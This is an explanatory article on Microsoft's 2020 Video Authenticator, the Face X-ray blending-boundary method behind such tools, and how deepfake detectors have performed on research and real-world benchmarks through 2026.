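# Microsoft Video Authenticator and the limits of deepfake detection since 2020

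## The 2020 announcement and who could use the tool

Microsoft Video Authenticator was a program that estimated how likely it was that AI had manipulated a photo or video. Microsoft announced it on 1 September 2020, nine weeks before the US presidential election, and offered it only to organisations involved in the democratic process, such as newsrooms and political campaigns. In the blog post announcing the tool, two Microsoft executives predicted that deepfakes would eventually beat conventional detection technology.

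### Deepfakes, detectors and their errors

A deepfake is a photo, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. The best-known kind in 2020 was the face swap. The BBC's *Deepfake detection tool unveiled by Microsoft* explained how it works. A user gives the software many still photos of, say, a politician, and video footage of an actor. The software then generates a video in which the politician's face appears on the actor's body and follows the actor's expressions and lip movements. Face swaps became widely known in early 2018, and by 2020 some apps needed only one selfie.

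A detector is a program that judges whether a media file is fake by examining only the file itself, without relying on any mark from its maker. Developers train a detector on examples of authentic and fake media, and its accuracy depends heavily on which examples they choose. A model that spots wholly AI-generated images may fail on a face-swapped video, as the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* points out.

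Most detectors give a confidence score, the percentage chance that the media was manipulated. Someone has to choose the score above which an item is called fake. Any cut-off can produce false positives, where authentic media is labelled fake, and false negatives, where the detector misses a deepfake. A higher cut-off means fewer false positives and more false negatives. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

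Even a good detector can flag mostly authentic videos when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 videos are deepfakes, and a detector misclassifies 5% of the fakes and 5% of the authentic videos. It will flag 95 deepfakes and 4,995 authentic videos, so fewer than 2% of the flagged videos will be fake. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) raised this problem for anyone who wants to scan a whole social media platform. The problem is less severe for a service that examines only videos somebody already finds suspicious, such as the one that received Microsoft's tool.

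### The post of 1 September 2020

Tom Burt, Microsoft's corporate vice president for customer security and trust, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, wrote the announcement, *New steps to combat disinformation*. They presented the tool as part of a wider programme that also included a quiz on spotting deepfakes and radio advertisements urging people to check a source before sharing it. As evidence that disinformation was widespread, they cited Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who had catalogued 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019.

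Video Authenticator gave a still photo a single confidence score, and for a video it could score each frame in real time. It detected the blending boundary, the edge where an inserted face is merged into the original picture, and subtle fading or greyscale elements that a viewer might not see. Microsoft Research developed the technology with the company's Responsible AI team and its AETHER Committee, an internal advisory board on responsible technology.

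Microsoft built the tool using a public dataset called FaceForensics++. Popular Science's *Microsoft's new video authenticator could help weed out dangerous deepfakes* put the dataset at 1.5 million images from 1,000 videos. Microsoft then tested the tool on the much larger dataset from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge.

In their post, Burt and Horvitz reported no accuracy figure, AUC or rate for either kind of error from the test, and Popular Science noted at the time that Microsoft had shared no success rate. One publicity image showed a face that the tool rated as fake with 100 percent confidence, but a newsroom could not learn from one well-chosen example how often such a score is wrong. Microsoft presumably had the numbers, since it had run the tool on a standard test set, but Burt and Horvitz did not explain in the post why they left them out.

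The two executives were much more open about the limits of detection. They wrote that because deepfakes come from AI that can continue to learn, it is "inevitable that they will beat conventional detection technology". In the short run, including the coming US election, they thought advanced detectors could still help "discerning users" identify deepfakes. But methods of making fakes would grow more sophisticated, and every AI detection method sometimes fails, so people had to be ready for the deepfakes that got through. In the longer term, they wrote, the world would need stronger ways to maintain and certify the authenticity of news and other media.

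The point about failure rates is the easiest part of this argument to defend because it holds for any detector. It would justify work on certifying authentic media even if deepfakes stopped improving. The word "inevitable" is harder to defend. Burt and Horvitz gave no date for the forecast and did not define "conventional", and their reason, that AI can keep learning, applies to detectors as well as generators.

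Forgers have an advantage because they can test a deepfake against existing detectors before releasing it, while the people who build detectors often have to wait for new fakes to appear. One common way of making synthetic media even includes a detector. Leibowicz and colleagues describe how developers train a generator to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell synthetic media from authentic media. As the discriminator improves, so does the generator. A forger who gets hold of a deepfake detector can train a generator against it in the same way.

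Nina Schick, who wrote the book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, welcomed Microsoft's tool but similarly told the BBC that generation would improve along with detection and that no single tool would ever catch every kind of manipulation. Horvitz has held to this position. In May 2022, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI detection would not be reliable in the long run, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft says DOD needs to be better at detecting synthetic identities*. The Decoder reported that a 2026 Microsoft report gives detectors an explicitly secondary role.

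In the same post that introduced Video Authenticator as a stopgap, Microsoft announced a long-term remedy. It consisted of a tool that let publishers attach digital certificates to their content and a reader that let audiences check them. The technology was for use in Project Origin, an initiative of the BBC and other media companies.

### Reality Defender 2020

Microsoft did not sell Video Authenticator or offer it for download. Organisations could get access only through Reality Defender 2020 (RD2020), an election programme of the AI Foundation. The foundation was a San Francisco enterprise with a commercial and a nonprofit side. The nonprofit side had launched RD2020 in November 2019, ten months before Microsoft's announcement, to help candidates, campaigns, parties, news organisations, fact-checkers and social media platforms deal with suspicious videos.

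Journalists and campaigns could submit a video through a web page. Several forensic algorithms from the AI Foundation and its partners then analysed it, and an automated report followed within minutes. Forensic researchers and fact-checkers reviewed the video by hand if the automated analysis detected manipulation or gave a low-confidence result. The reports covered only whether someone had manipulated the video, not why.

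This arrangement protected fairly well against false positives, because a person looked at every video the software flagged. It protected less well against false negatives, because the published procedure did not send a deepfake to a human reviewer if the models confidently passed it as authentic. The AI Foundation hoped to reduce errors by combining different research techniques, which is sensible as long as the techniques fail on different videos. However, Reality Defender had grown out of an investment in the FaceForensics project at the Technical University of Munich. Microsoft built Video Authenticator on a dataset from the same project, so it may have missed some of the same deepfakes as the tools already in Reality Defender.

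Accounts differ on what participating newsrooms got. The BBC reported that the AI Foundation would provide the tool to news publishers and campaigns for free. Popular Science described a service that would check suspect media they submitted. Either way, the AI Foundation was to guide users through the limitations of deepfake detection and the ethical questions it raises.

### The case for restricted access, and its cost

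The BBC reported that Microsoft kept the tool from the public so that bad actors could not use its code to teach their deepfake generators to evade it. Leibowicz and colleagues, who consulted ten people from media, civil society and industry, called this problem the "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. They said their analysis applied to efforts including Microsoft's partnership with Reality Defender.

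How easily a forger can evade a detector depends on what outsiders can do with it. If its developers publish the trained model, a determined forger can learn to hide the traces it detects. If they keep the model private but let anyone submit files, the forger can alter a deepfake slightly and resubmit it until a version passes. If the detector catches 99.9 percent of these versions and each attempt has an independent chance of passing, the forger needs about 1,000 attempts on average, which a script can make in an afternoon.

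Vetting a detector's users and limiting their queries prevents most attempts to test fakes against it, and RD2020 took roughly this approach. A hostile government might still steal a reporter's password and test its fakes through the reporter's account. Leibowicz and colleagues also stress that even a secret detector will perform poorly on kinds of synthetic media missing from its training data.

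If developers share too little, fewer researchers work on detection and most of the people who need the latest tools never get them. Because Microsoft published no accuracy figure for Video Authenticator and gave the public no access to it, outsiders also could not measure how well it worked, and its users had to take the confidence score on trust.

The tool was available only through a programme for a US election, yet only 26 percent of the catalogued influence campaigns targeted the United States, according to figures that Burt and Horvitz cited. Other targets included Armenia, Brazil, South Africa, Taiwan and Ukraine. Leibowicz and colleagues thought that access restrictions might ease the dilemma in wealthier countries, but they worried that too little would be invested in the vetting bodies and forensic services that everyone else would have to rely on.

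A case from Myanmar shows what can happen to people without access to Video Authenticator. In March 2021, after the military coup, a video appeared in which a detained politician described giving gold and cash to the country's ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. The politician's face and voice seemed distorted, and many viewers suspected a deepfake. Amateur investigators ran the video through an online detector unconnected with Microsoft and got a result of over 90 percent certainty that it was fake. WITNESS (2021), a human rights organisation that works with video, concluded that it probably was not a deepfake. The investigators did not know how the detector worked or when it failed, and they had no expert to ask.

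This can be read as an argument for Microsoft's caution, since an open tool used by untrained people seems to have produced a false positive during a political crisis. WITNESS agrees that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful", but it does not conclude that outsiders should go without detection tools. With the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of technology companies and civil society groups, it held focus groups of journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, but they also wanted open tools for the most vulnerable and under-resourced groups. They were wary of easy assumptions about who the intermediary should be, because a country's dominant media house may have ties to its government.

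They also wanted training and somewhere to send the hardest cases. RD2020 offered a version of both, through guidance and human review, but only to people involved in one election. The Myanmar case makes limiting its help to that group harder to defend than its caution, because the investigators there lacked expert help far more than software.

### What became of the tool

Most of the deepfakes that RD2020 was preparing for did not appear. Reality Defender grew out of a nonprofit research initiative and became a company in 2021, according to its *Company and Culture*. In *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a promotional article from Amazon Web Services, the company's chief executive, Ben Colman, recalled that the team had built a tool to detect deepfakes from the election and then realised "there were no deepfakes in the 2020 election". Colman was explaining why the company had been years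 ahead of its market, so the claim needs checking.

Independent accounts support a weaker version of that claim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), Todd Helmus of the research organisation RAND wrote that some commentators had expected a deepfake video to upend the election, but "the deepfakes did not come". Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, concluded that malicious political deepfakes had played a minor role. Matthew Ferraro, a former CIA analyst interviewed for Code and Dagger's *Deepfakes Didn't Disrupt the Presidential Election, But What's Next?* (2020), mentioned only minor instances, including a clip President Trump had retweeted in which Joe Biden's tongue appeared to wag.

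However, "no deepfakes" is too strong. The campaign group RepresentUs released advertisements in which deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were damaging their own democracy. The advertisements disclosed that they were fake, with a tagline that Fortune (2020) quoted as beginning "This footage isn't real". The author photo of "Martin Aspen" was deceptive. Aspen was the supposed investigator behind a 64-page dossier on the alleged Chinese business connections of Biden's son Hunter. Meneses recounts that journalists exposed him as an invention and his portrait as AI-generated. Video Authenticator might not have detected the portrait, because the tool was built to find the blending boundary around an inserted face, and a wholly generated image has no such boundary.

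Explanations for why so few deepfakes appeared are conjecture. Meneses credits stricter platform rules, new state laws, the difficulty of the technology and greater public awareness, but concedes that platforms may have blocked some deepfakes before anyone saw them. Hany Farid, a specialist in visual misinformation at the University of California, Berkeley, who sat on the AI Foundation's nonprofit board, offered a simpler explanation. In NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020), he compared a deepfake to a bazooka and ordinary video splicing to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". A tool for finding AI manipulation was unsuited to detecting such simple edits. The BBC reported that one crudely edited clip, which made Biden appear to fall asleep during a television interview, drew more than two million views.

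Reality Defender later moved away from restricted access. *Launch HN* (bpcrd, 2025), a Hacker News post by a user writing as "Ben from Reality Defender", announced a public programming interface that would let anyone use the company's detection platform with two lines of code. This is close to the open querying that the 2020 arrangement was meant to prevent, though a company can still limit and monitor queries.

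In May 2023, Park (2023) asked on a Microsoft support forum, *Does anyone know how to use Microsoft Video Authenticator?* A moderator who worked for Microsoft replied, "I think this service or technology has not been made generally available", and attributed this to changes in the company's policy on responsible AI. The moderator suggested Azure Face, Microsoft's face-analysis service, as the closest substitute, but added that its sensitive features would be retired that year. This was one employee's tentative answer, not a company statement. The sources consulted contain no count of the videos Video Authenticator examined, verdict on a particular campaign clip, published results or other record of its use, and no notice of its retirement.

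## How a blending-boundary detector works and where it fails

Microsoft published no technical paper under the name Video Authenticator, so outsiders can only infer its method from a few sentences in the announcement. Those sentences closely match Face X-ray, a detector from Microsoft Research Asia and Peking University. Eight months before the announcement, *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (Li, Bao et al., 2019) had described a neural network that draws the blending boundary of a face swap as a greyscale image. In the announcement, Burt and Horvitz also mentioned a blending boundary and greyscale elements, and they credited Microsoft Research with the technology. Both teams used FaceForensics++ and data from the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

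Microsoft also patented the method. The application, *Forgery Detection of Face Image* (2023), describes the same greyscale image as a "face X-ray" and covers extracting frames from a video to check them for a boundary. Microsoft's licensing company received the patent on 1 April 2025, according to Trea's *Hao Yang*, a database page listing that inventor's patents.

Burt and Horvitz did not name Face X-ray, so its link to Video Authenticator remains an inference. Popular Science reported that the tool often found its clues in movement, because face swaps tend to break down when a person turns quickly or something passes in front of the face. That fits less well with Face X-ray, which examines one image at a time and cannot compare frames, although it could still catch a bad frame that such movement produced. Even if Microsoft started from Face X-ray, its engineers may have changed the method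 a good deal before September 2020.

### Finding the edge of an inserted face

Face-swapping software finds the face in the original picture, synthesises a new one, and blends it into the picture. Most detectors before Face X-ray learned to spot flaws from the synthesis stage, which differ from one program to the next. Li and colleagues focused on blending because most face-manipulation programs of the time shared that step.

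For every pixel, the software calculates:

blended image = M·F + (1 − M)·B

Here F is the new face, B is the original picture, which provides the background, and M is the mask, a map with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel comes entirely from the new face where M is 1 and entirely from the background where M is 0. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the new face and 100 in the background, the blended pixel has a brightness of 190 when M = 0.9 and 150 when M = 0.5. The mask usually falls gradually from 1 to 0 around the edge of the face, so that viewers see no hard line. The "subtle fading" in Microsoft's description may refer to this transition.

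Li and colleagues defined the X-ray of a picture, again pixel by pixel, as:

X-ray = 4·M·(1 − M)

Well inside the inserted face, M = 1 and the X-ray is 4 × 1 × 0 = 0, which is black. Well outside it, M = 0 and the X-ray is also black. Where the new face has just begun to fade, at M = 0.9, the X-ray is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, a dark grey. Halfway through the transition, at M = 0.5, it reaches 1, which is white. The factor of 4 makes the scale run from 0 to 1, because M·(1 − M) never exceeds 0.25. The X-ray of a face swap is therefore a bright ring on a black background, while that of an authentic photo is black all over.

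If the mask M jumped straight from 1 to 0, the X-ray would be black even for a forgery, so Li and colleagues slightly blurred any hard-edged mask before applying the formula.

The detector has only the finished picture, not the forger's mask, so it has to estimate the X-ray from faint traces in the pixels. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the others from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern. Sensor noise, white balancing and lossy compression also leave marks, and AI image generators can leave their own. These marks tend to be similar across a single picture. When a forger combines two pictures, the marks change at the blending boundary, even if the colours match so well that no viewer would notice.

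Blending also weakens random noise. If F and B carry independent noise of equal strength, the variance of the noise in a blended pixel is M² + (1 − M)² times the original, or 1 − 2·M·(1 − M). At M = 0.5, blending removes half the variance. The proportion lost is always half the X-ray value, so under these simple assumptions the X-ray also maps where blending has made the picture unnaturally smooth. Real pictures are more complicated, so Li and colleagues trained a network instead of measuring the noise directly.

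### Training without deepfakes

Training the network required many forged pictures with known X-rays, which Li and colleagues made without deepfake software. They started with an authentic image of a face and located its landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth. They then searched other training videos for the 100 faces with the most similar landmarks and picked one at random. They drew a mask around the original face's landmarks, distorted its shape at random and blurred its edge. After matching the average colours, they blended the second face into the original picture and calculated the exact X-ray from the mask. For unaltered images, the correct answer was an all-black X-ray.

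Both faces in such a composite are authentic, so the network cannot learn the flaws of a particular deepfake program and has mainly the blending boundary left to learn. Varying the mask matters because some programs replace a whole face and others only the area around the mouth. When Li and colleagues left out the random distortion, AUC on FaceForensics++ fell from 98.52% to 93.92%.

The trained network turns an input image into an estimated X-ray. A small classifier then averages the brightness of the X-ray's pixels and converts that average into the probability that the image is a blend, which would be the confidence score. Because the score is based only on an average, it does not show whether the bright pixels form a ring around a face or are scattered across the picture. An analyst who can see the X-ray can check this, an advantage over a detector that returns only a percentage.

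Drawing the X-ray also makes the score more accurate. During training, Li and colleagues gave errors in the X-ray 100 times as much weight as errors in the final classification. When they gave X-ray errors no weight, AUC dropped from 98.5% to 94.5%.

### The 2019 results

The fakes in FaceForensics++ come from four programs. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace a person's face with someone else's, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change the person's expression.

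An ordinary classifier called Xception showed why detectors needed to become more general. Trained on fakes made with DeepFakes, it scored an AUC of 99.38% on that program's output, but 75.05% on Face2Face and 49.13% on FaceSwap, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to recognise mistakes specific to DeepFakes. Face X-ray, trained only on blended authentic images, scored 98.52% across four programs, including these three, and at least 98.13% on each.

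Much of that gain came from the training images. Xception reached 95.85% once Li and colleagues trained it on the same blended images, less than three points behind Face X-ray. The X-ray made a bigger difference when the only fakes in the training set came from DeepFakes, with Face X-ray scoring 90.62% across the four programs and Xception 76.34%.

Baining Guo, a senior manager at Microsoft Research Asia who co-wrote the Face X-ray paper, made a broader claim in *鉴别假脸 微软Face X-Ray给换脸图像“照X光”* (2020), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He said the average recognition rate was above 95%, whether or not the face-swapping algorithm was already known. That fairly describes the results on FaceForensics++. But Li and colleagues had made their blended training images from the authentic videos in that dataset, and the detector performed much worse on some of the other datasets they tried.

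| Test data (AUC, %) | Xception, trained on FaceForensics++ | Face X-ray, trained on blended authentic images | Face X-ray, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's DeepfakeDetection | 87.86 | 93.47 | 95.40 |
| Early Deepfake Detection Challenge data | 48.98 | 71.15 | 80.92 |
| Celeb-DF | 36.19 | 74.76 | 80.58 |

Celeb-DF was a newer collection whose deepfakes had fewer visible flaws. Xception scored 36.19% on it, which was worse than guessing, because it tended to rate authentic videos as more suspicious than fakes. Face X-ray did clearly better, but its errors would still have been a serious problem for a newsroom. On the early challenge data, the version that used only blended images had an equal error rate of 32.62%. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, it would mislabel about a third of the authentic items and miss about a third of the fakes.

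The figures of 71.15% and 80.92% are the closest available substitutes for Microsoft's unpublished result on the full challenge dataset, but they are weak evidence of the finished tool's performance if Microsoft used a different method or substantially improved this one.

### Compression and adaptable forgers

The traces that reveal a blending boundary are fragile. Face X-ray's AUC was 87.35% on a lightly compressed version of FaceForensics++ and 61.6% on a heavily compressed one. Li and colleagues also warned that low resolution hides the evidence. This is a problem for a tool meant to check political videos, because a clip may have been compressed and resized several times before a journalist receives it. A forger can also compress a video on purpose.

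A forger can also make detection harder by changing how the face is blended in. Li and colleagues trained Face X-ray on the simple mixing formula and then tested it on Poisson blending, which matches changes in brightness across the edge instead of mixing the pixel values directly. AUC fell from 99.46% to 94.62%, and the equal error rate rose from 1.50% to 11.41%. The detector still worked well on faces blended by a neural network.

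A blending-boundary detector can catch a face swap even when the face itself is well made. Several of the same researchers built FaceShifter, a face-swapping system that makes fuller use of the lighting and other attributes of the target picture and can handle objects in front of the face. In *Advancing High Fidelity Identity Swapping for Forgery Detection* (2020), they reported that an existing detection algorithm performed poorly on FaceShifter's output, but presented Face X-ray as an exception.

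But Li and colleagues wrote that someone could design images specifically to defeat Face X-ray, and called this "inevitable" in an arms race between forgery and detection. Burt and Horvitz used the same word the following year. Guo compared the contest to the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Later detectors depended on blending in much the same way, often without their developers intending it. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, tested this by varying the labels on some training images. A network they trained on FaceForensics++ averaged an AUC of 89.3% across 15 datasets. They then added authentic faces blended with altered copies of themselves to the training data. Labelling these images fake raised the average to 91.1%, while labelling them authentic lowered it to 82.8%. The added images contained no AI-generated content, so labelling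 them authentic should not have hurt the network so much if it relied mainly on the flaws of generators.

The same dependence can produce false positives. Yermakov and colleagues took 178 authentic videos, brightened the faces by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge. GenD, a leading detector that the group had developed, separated the edited videos from authentic ones with an AUC above 96%, although the edit involved no AI. With a blurred edge, GenD needed a brightness change of about 60% to do as well. Such a detector could therefore flag a harmless retouch as a deepfake, and a forger could make a face swap harder to detect by softening its edge.

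### Video with nothing pasted in

Face X-ray works only if the forger has blended something into an existing picture. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail on an entirely synthetic image. But they thought convincing fake news videos would usually require blending, because software at the time was unlikely to generate a realistic picture with exactly the background a forger wanted.

Video generators have since removed that obstacle, because a text-to-video model can produce the face, the background and everything else in the frame together. In the blending formula, M is then 1 at every pixel, so the X-ray is 4 × 1 × 0 = 0 everywhere. The correct X-ray of a fully generated video is therefore all black, like that of an authentic video. More training or a larger network would not solve this, because even a detector that estimated every X-ray perfectly could not tell the two apart.

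*TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on 19 datasets released between 2019 and 2026. The best detector had an average AUC of 96.2% on the ten datasets made by blending, but none exceeded 78.1% on the five datasets of fully generated faces. Among detectors designed for AI-generated images in general, the best averaged 73.8% on the fully generated faces.

The comparison did not include Face X-ray, but it included a close successor, Self-Blended Images, a detector trained on authentic faces blended with altered copies of themselves. Its scores average about 86% on the blended datasets and 62% on the fully generated ones. It scored about 66% on videos from Google's Veo 3 and about 58% on videos from xAI's Grok, the latter not far above guessing. These videos contain no inserted face, so even that modest success must come from something other than a blending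 boundary.

Some detectors do worse than chance on fully generated faces. In the group's study of blending, GenD scored 99.6% on the face swaps in the RedFace dataset but 23.9% on the fully generated faces, which it usually rated as more authentic than the real ones.

The training data accounts for much of this failure. In *TwinD*, Yermakov and colleagues trained the same network on several sets of images. When they used only FaceForensics++ fakes, its AUC was 24.4 points lower on fully generated faces than with their complete training set, but only 1.3 points lower on blended fakes. Video Authenticator was built on the same dataset, so it would probably have struggled with fully generated video even if its design had little in common with Face X-ray.

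Fully generated video still contains traces that a detector can use. Many recent generators work with a compressed representation of a video, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The decoder leaves faint marks across each frame. Yermakov and colleagues trained a new detector, TwinD, to recognise these marks by passing authentic frames through the encoder and decoder of one video generator. They then put some original pixels back so that the detector would learn to find the marks even when they covered only part of a frame. They also trained it on blended images and on FaceForensics++.

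TwinD averaged 95.6% on the fully generated datasets, including 95.1% on Veo 3 and 97.4% on Grok, although its training data contained no videos from either generator. When the researchers removed the decoded frames from training, the average on fully generated faces fell by 18.1 points, while performance on blended fakes barely changed. Detection is therefore still possible without a blending boundary, but the evidence that replaces it is also fragile. Added noise and reduced resolution hurt TwinD more than they hurt earlier detectors, probably because both hide the fine marks that the decoder leaves.

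## How well detectors have worked since 2020

Microsoft tested Video Authenticator on data from the Deepfake Detection Challenge but did not publish the results. The scores of the challenge's entrants still show what a good detector could do in 2020. Since then, researchers have increasingly tested detectors on deepfakes that people came across online. Most detectors do much worse on those, although the best commercial ones now handle still images fairly well.

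### The 2020 baseline

Facebook ran the challenge as an open competition. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company commissioned footage of 3,426 paid actors, who had all agreed to let software alter their faces. Face swapping takes a lot of computing time, so only 960 of the actors appear in the dataset. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. The team blended each new face into the original frame along a narrow strip at the face's edge, which left the kind of boundary that Microsoft had designed its tool to find.

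The organisers ranked 2,114 teams on 10,000 clips that no team had seen. Half of the clips were deepfakes and the other half were real. Half of the full set came from the internet, and the rest showed actors who were not in the training set.

The ranking used log loss, a measure that punishes confident mistakes. If p is the probability that a detector gives to the correct answer for a clip, then:

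log loss = the average of −ln(p) over all clips

A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always outputs a 50% probability scores ln 2, or about 0.693. Roughly four in ten submissions scored worse than 0.693.

The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.198 on the challenge's own footage and 0.661 on the internet videos. A detector would get the first score by giving the correct answer a probability of 82% every time, and the second by giving it 52%. On internet videos, the winning entry was therefore barely more informative than a detector that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake.

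The detectors were better at ranking videos than at giving each one a percentage. The best AUC on the internet videos was 73.4%. Seferbekov's detector could also pick out the most obvious fakes. With a cut-off strict enough to catch only 10% of the internet deepfakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. With a cut-off that caught 90% of the deepfakes, only 54% of the flagged videos were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues thought such a model could be valuable to an analyst, but called detection "extremely difficult and still an unsolved problem".

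### Deepfakes from social media

By 2024, many published detectors had near-perfect scores on research datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from that year. Social media users had flagged the material as possibly AI-made, or had sent it to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service used mainly by journalists. It came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled it by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded anything they could not classify.

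The table shows AUC in percent. The first three columns of figures are averages for three open-source detectors per medium, and the last column shows results for the best commercial product.

| Medium | Earlier test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Deepfake-Eval-2024, after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 93 | 55 | 70 | 79 |
| Audio | 100 | 51 | 90 | 93 |
| Images | 97 | 54 | 62 | 90 |

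Chandra and colleagues reported that detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Averaging their scores for individual detectors gives the same figures for audio and images, but a fall of about 41% for video. Either way, the detectors did little better than guessing.

People tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves, so the sample was harder than a random selection of deepfakes would be. Results on it are a poor guide to how many deepfakes a detector would catch across a whole platform, but much better for judging how it would perform at a service like RD2020, which received suspicious videos from journalists and campaigns.

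Seven companies, including Reality Defender, let the team test 22 commercial models on condition that it did not name them in the results. The most accurate models were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. When the image model called an image fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio score is probably too high because, when no source settled whether a recording was authentic, the labellers called it fake only if they could hear signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

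Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, a level no commercial model reached. They inferred this figure from a double-checked sample in which labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, rather than measuring it directly, and labellers who agree can still make the same mistake.

Some of the errors occurred because most video detectors are designed on the assumption that a manipulation affects a face and lasts for the whole clip. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces. It was 17% lower when someone had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face, and retraining did not fix this.

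Newer generators make fakes harder to detect, and so does the loss of detail when people share files. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev, two researchers at the identity-checking company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images and ran six open-source detectors on them. Self-Blended Images, the successor to Face X-ray, had an AUC of 95.5% on swaps from one popular program. After the researchers shrank the fakes to 128 pixels, its AUC fell to 38.6%, worse than guessing. They left the authentic photographs at full size, so the test was harsher than conditions on a platform that shrinks every upload.

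### Political deepfakes and paid tools

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Purdue University, is the closest test of the job Microsoft had in mind in 2020. It used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and of authentic media that people had wrongly called fake. Most came from the United States and from X, and outside fact-checkers or news organisations had verified each one.

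Among 15 detectors from universities and a US defence research programme, the best AUC was 74.78% for images and 73.67% for videos. The video figure almost equals the best score on internet videos in the 2020 challenge. Detectors may still have improved between the two tests, because the fakes had improved and the test sets have little in common. The defence programme had ended some time earlier, and two of its three detectors did worse than guessing on the images. Lin and colleagues suspect that nobody was updating the programme's detectors.

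Paid tools did better on images. Reality Defender, the company that grew out of RD2020, classified 93.5% of them correctly, with an AUC of 95.8%. It missed 5.5% of the fakes, and its overall accuracy implies that it also mislabelled 4 of the 32 authentic images. But four of the nine image tools scored below 65%, even though several companies advertised accuracy above 98%.

Video was harder for all three paid tools that accepted it. Hive had the best AUC of the three, 78.0%, but missed 66% of the fakes at its standard cut-off. Lin and colleagues describe the 66% as authentic videos labelled fake, but Hive's 44.5% accuracy is consistent only with missed fakes.

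Fakes made up 82% of the videos, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been right more often than any of the paid tools. Readers can therefore learn little from a detector's accuracy unless they also know the share of fakes in the test. AUC does not depend on that share.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general chatbot model, had the highest AUC in the study on both images (96.6%) and videos (85.3%). Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from looking things up online. Fact-checkers had already written about these items, so a chatbot might have found their conclusions instead of detecting the manipulation. That would still be useful to a reader, but not for a video too new to have been fact-checked.

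A later test is consistent with this suspicion. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) chose 100 difficult images for *VendorBench-100*, 79 fake and 21 authentic, and gave them neutral file names. An OpenAI model scored an AUC of 62.1%. The images were also harder, so looking things up may explain only part of the difference.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 systems. The median AUC was 90.0% for five commercial services, 63.2% for seven general chatbots and 56.6% for 24 open-source detectors. The best commercial service, Neural Defend, reached 97.9%, and the best open-source detector, DRCT, reached 86.6%, ahead of every chatbot. GenD, which had separated the face swaps in one research dataset almost perfectly, scored only 59.7%.

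The researchers call their collection a stress test, not a measure of everyday accuracy. It has only 21 authentic images, so a single false positive changes the error rate by almost five percentage points. It also contains no video, where the other studies found detectors weakest.

Even so, it showed that a detector with a high AUC can still miss most deepfakes at its standard cut-off. TruthScan, another commercial service, had an AUC of 92.3%, but its standard cut-off was so strict that it caught only 28 of the 79 fakes. It produced no false positives, and a less strict cut-off could have caught many more fakes.

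### How much retraining can repair

Part of the drop on Deepfake-Eval-2024 was avoidable. One of the image detectors in that study puts a very simple classifier on top of a large, pretrained vision model. After retraining, it answered "fake" for every image and was 63% accurate. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) tried the same approach with better settings and reached 81%, one percentage point below the best commercial model. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61% on the paper's test images.

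The main changes were a slower learning rate that was reset periodically and retraining the whole vision model instead of only the classifier. The improved detector could also find more than 30% of the deepfakes without flagging any authentic image, which would let a moderation team remove some fakes with little manual checking.

The three researchers trained their detector on 60% of the benchmark's images and tested it on the other 40%. Both parts came from the same year and the same sources. Their result is good evidence that a simple detector can learn to recognize the deepfakes of 2024 once someone has collected and labelled enough of them, but much weaker evidence that it can detect fakes from a new generator, for which no labelled examples exist yet.

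BitMind, a detection company, tries to shorten that delay by running a permanent contest. It rewards some participants for making synthetic media that current detectors miss, and others for building detectors that catch it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), written by two BitMind staff members, reports tests of the system as it stood in April 2026. Its AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 was 91.5% for images and 82.2% for video, slightly above the best commercial scores in the original study. Successive versions also got better at detecting media from generators that were missing from an older version's training data, with scores rising from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video.

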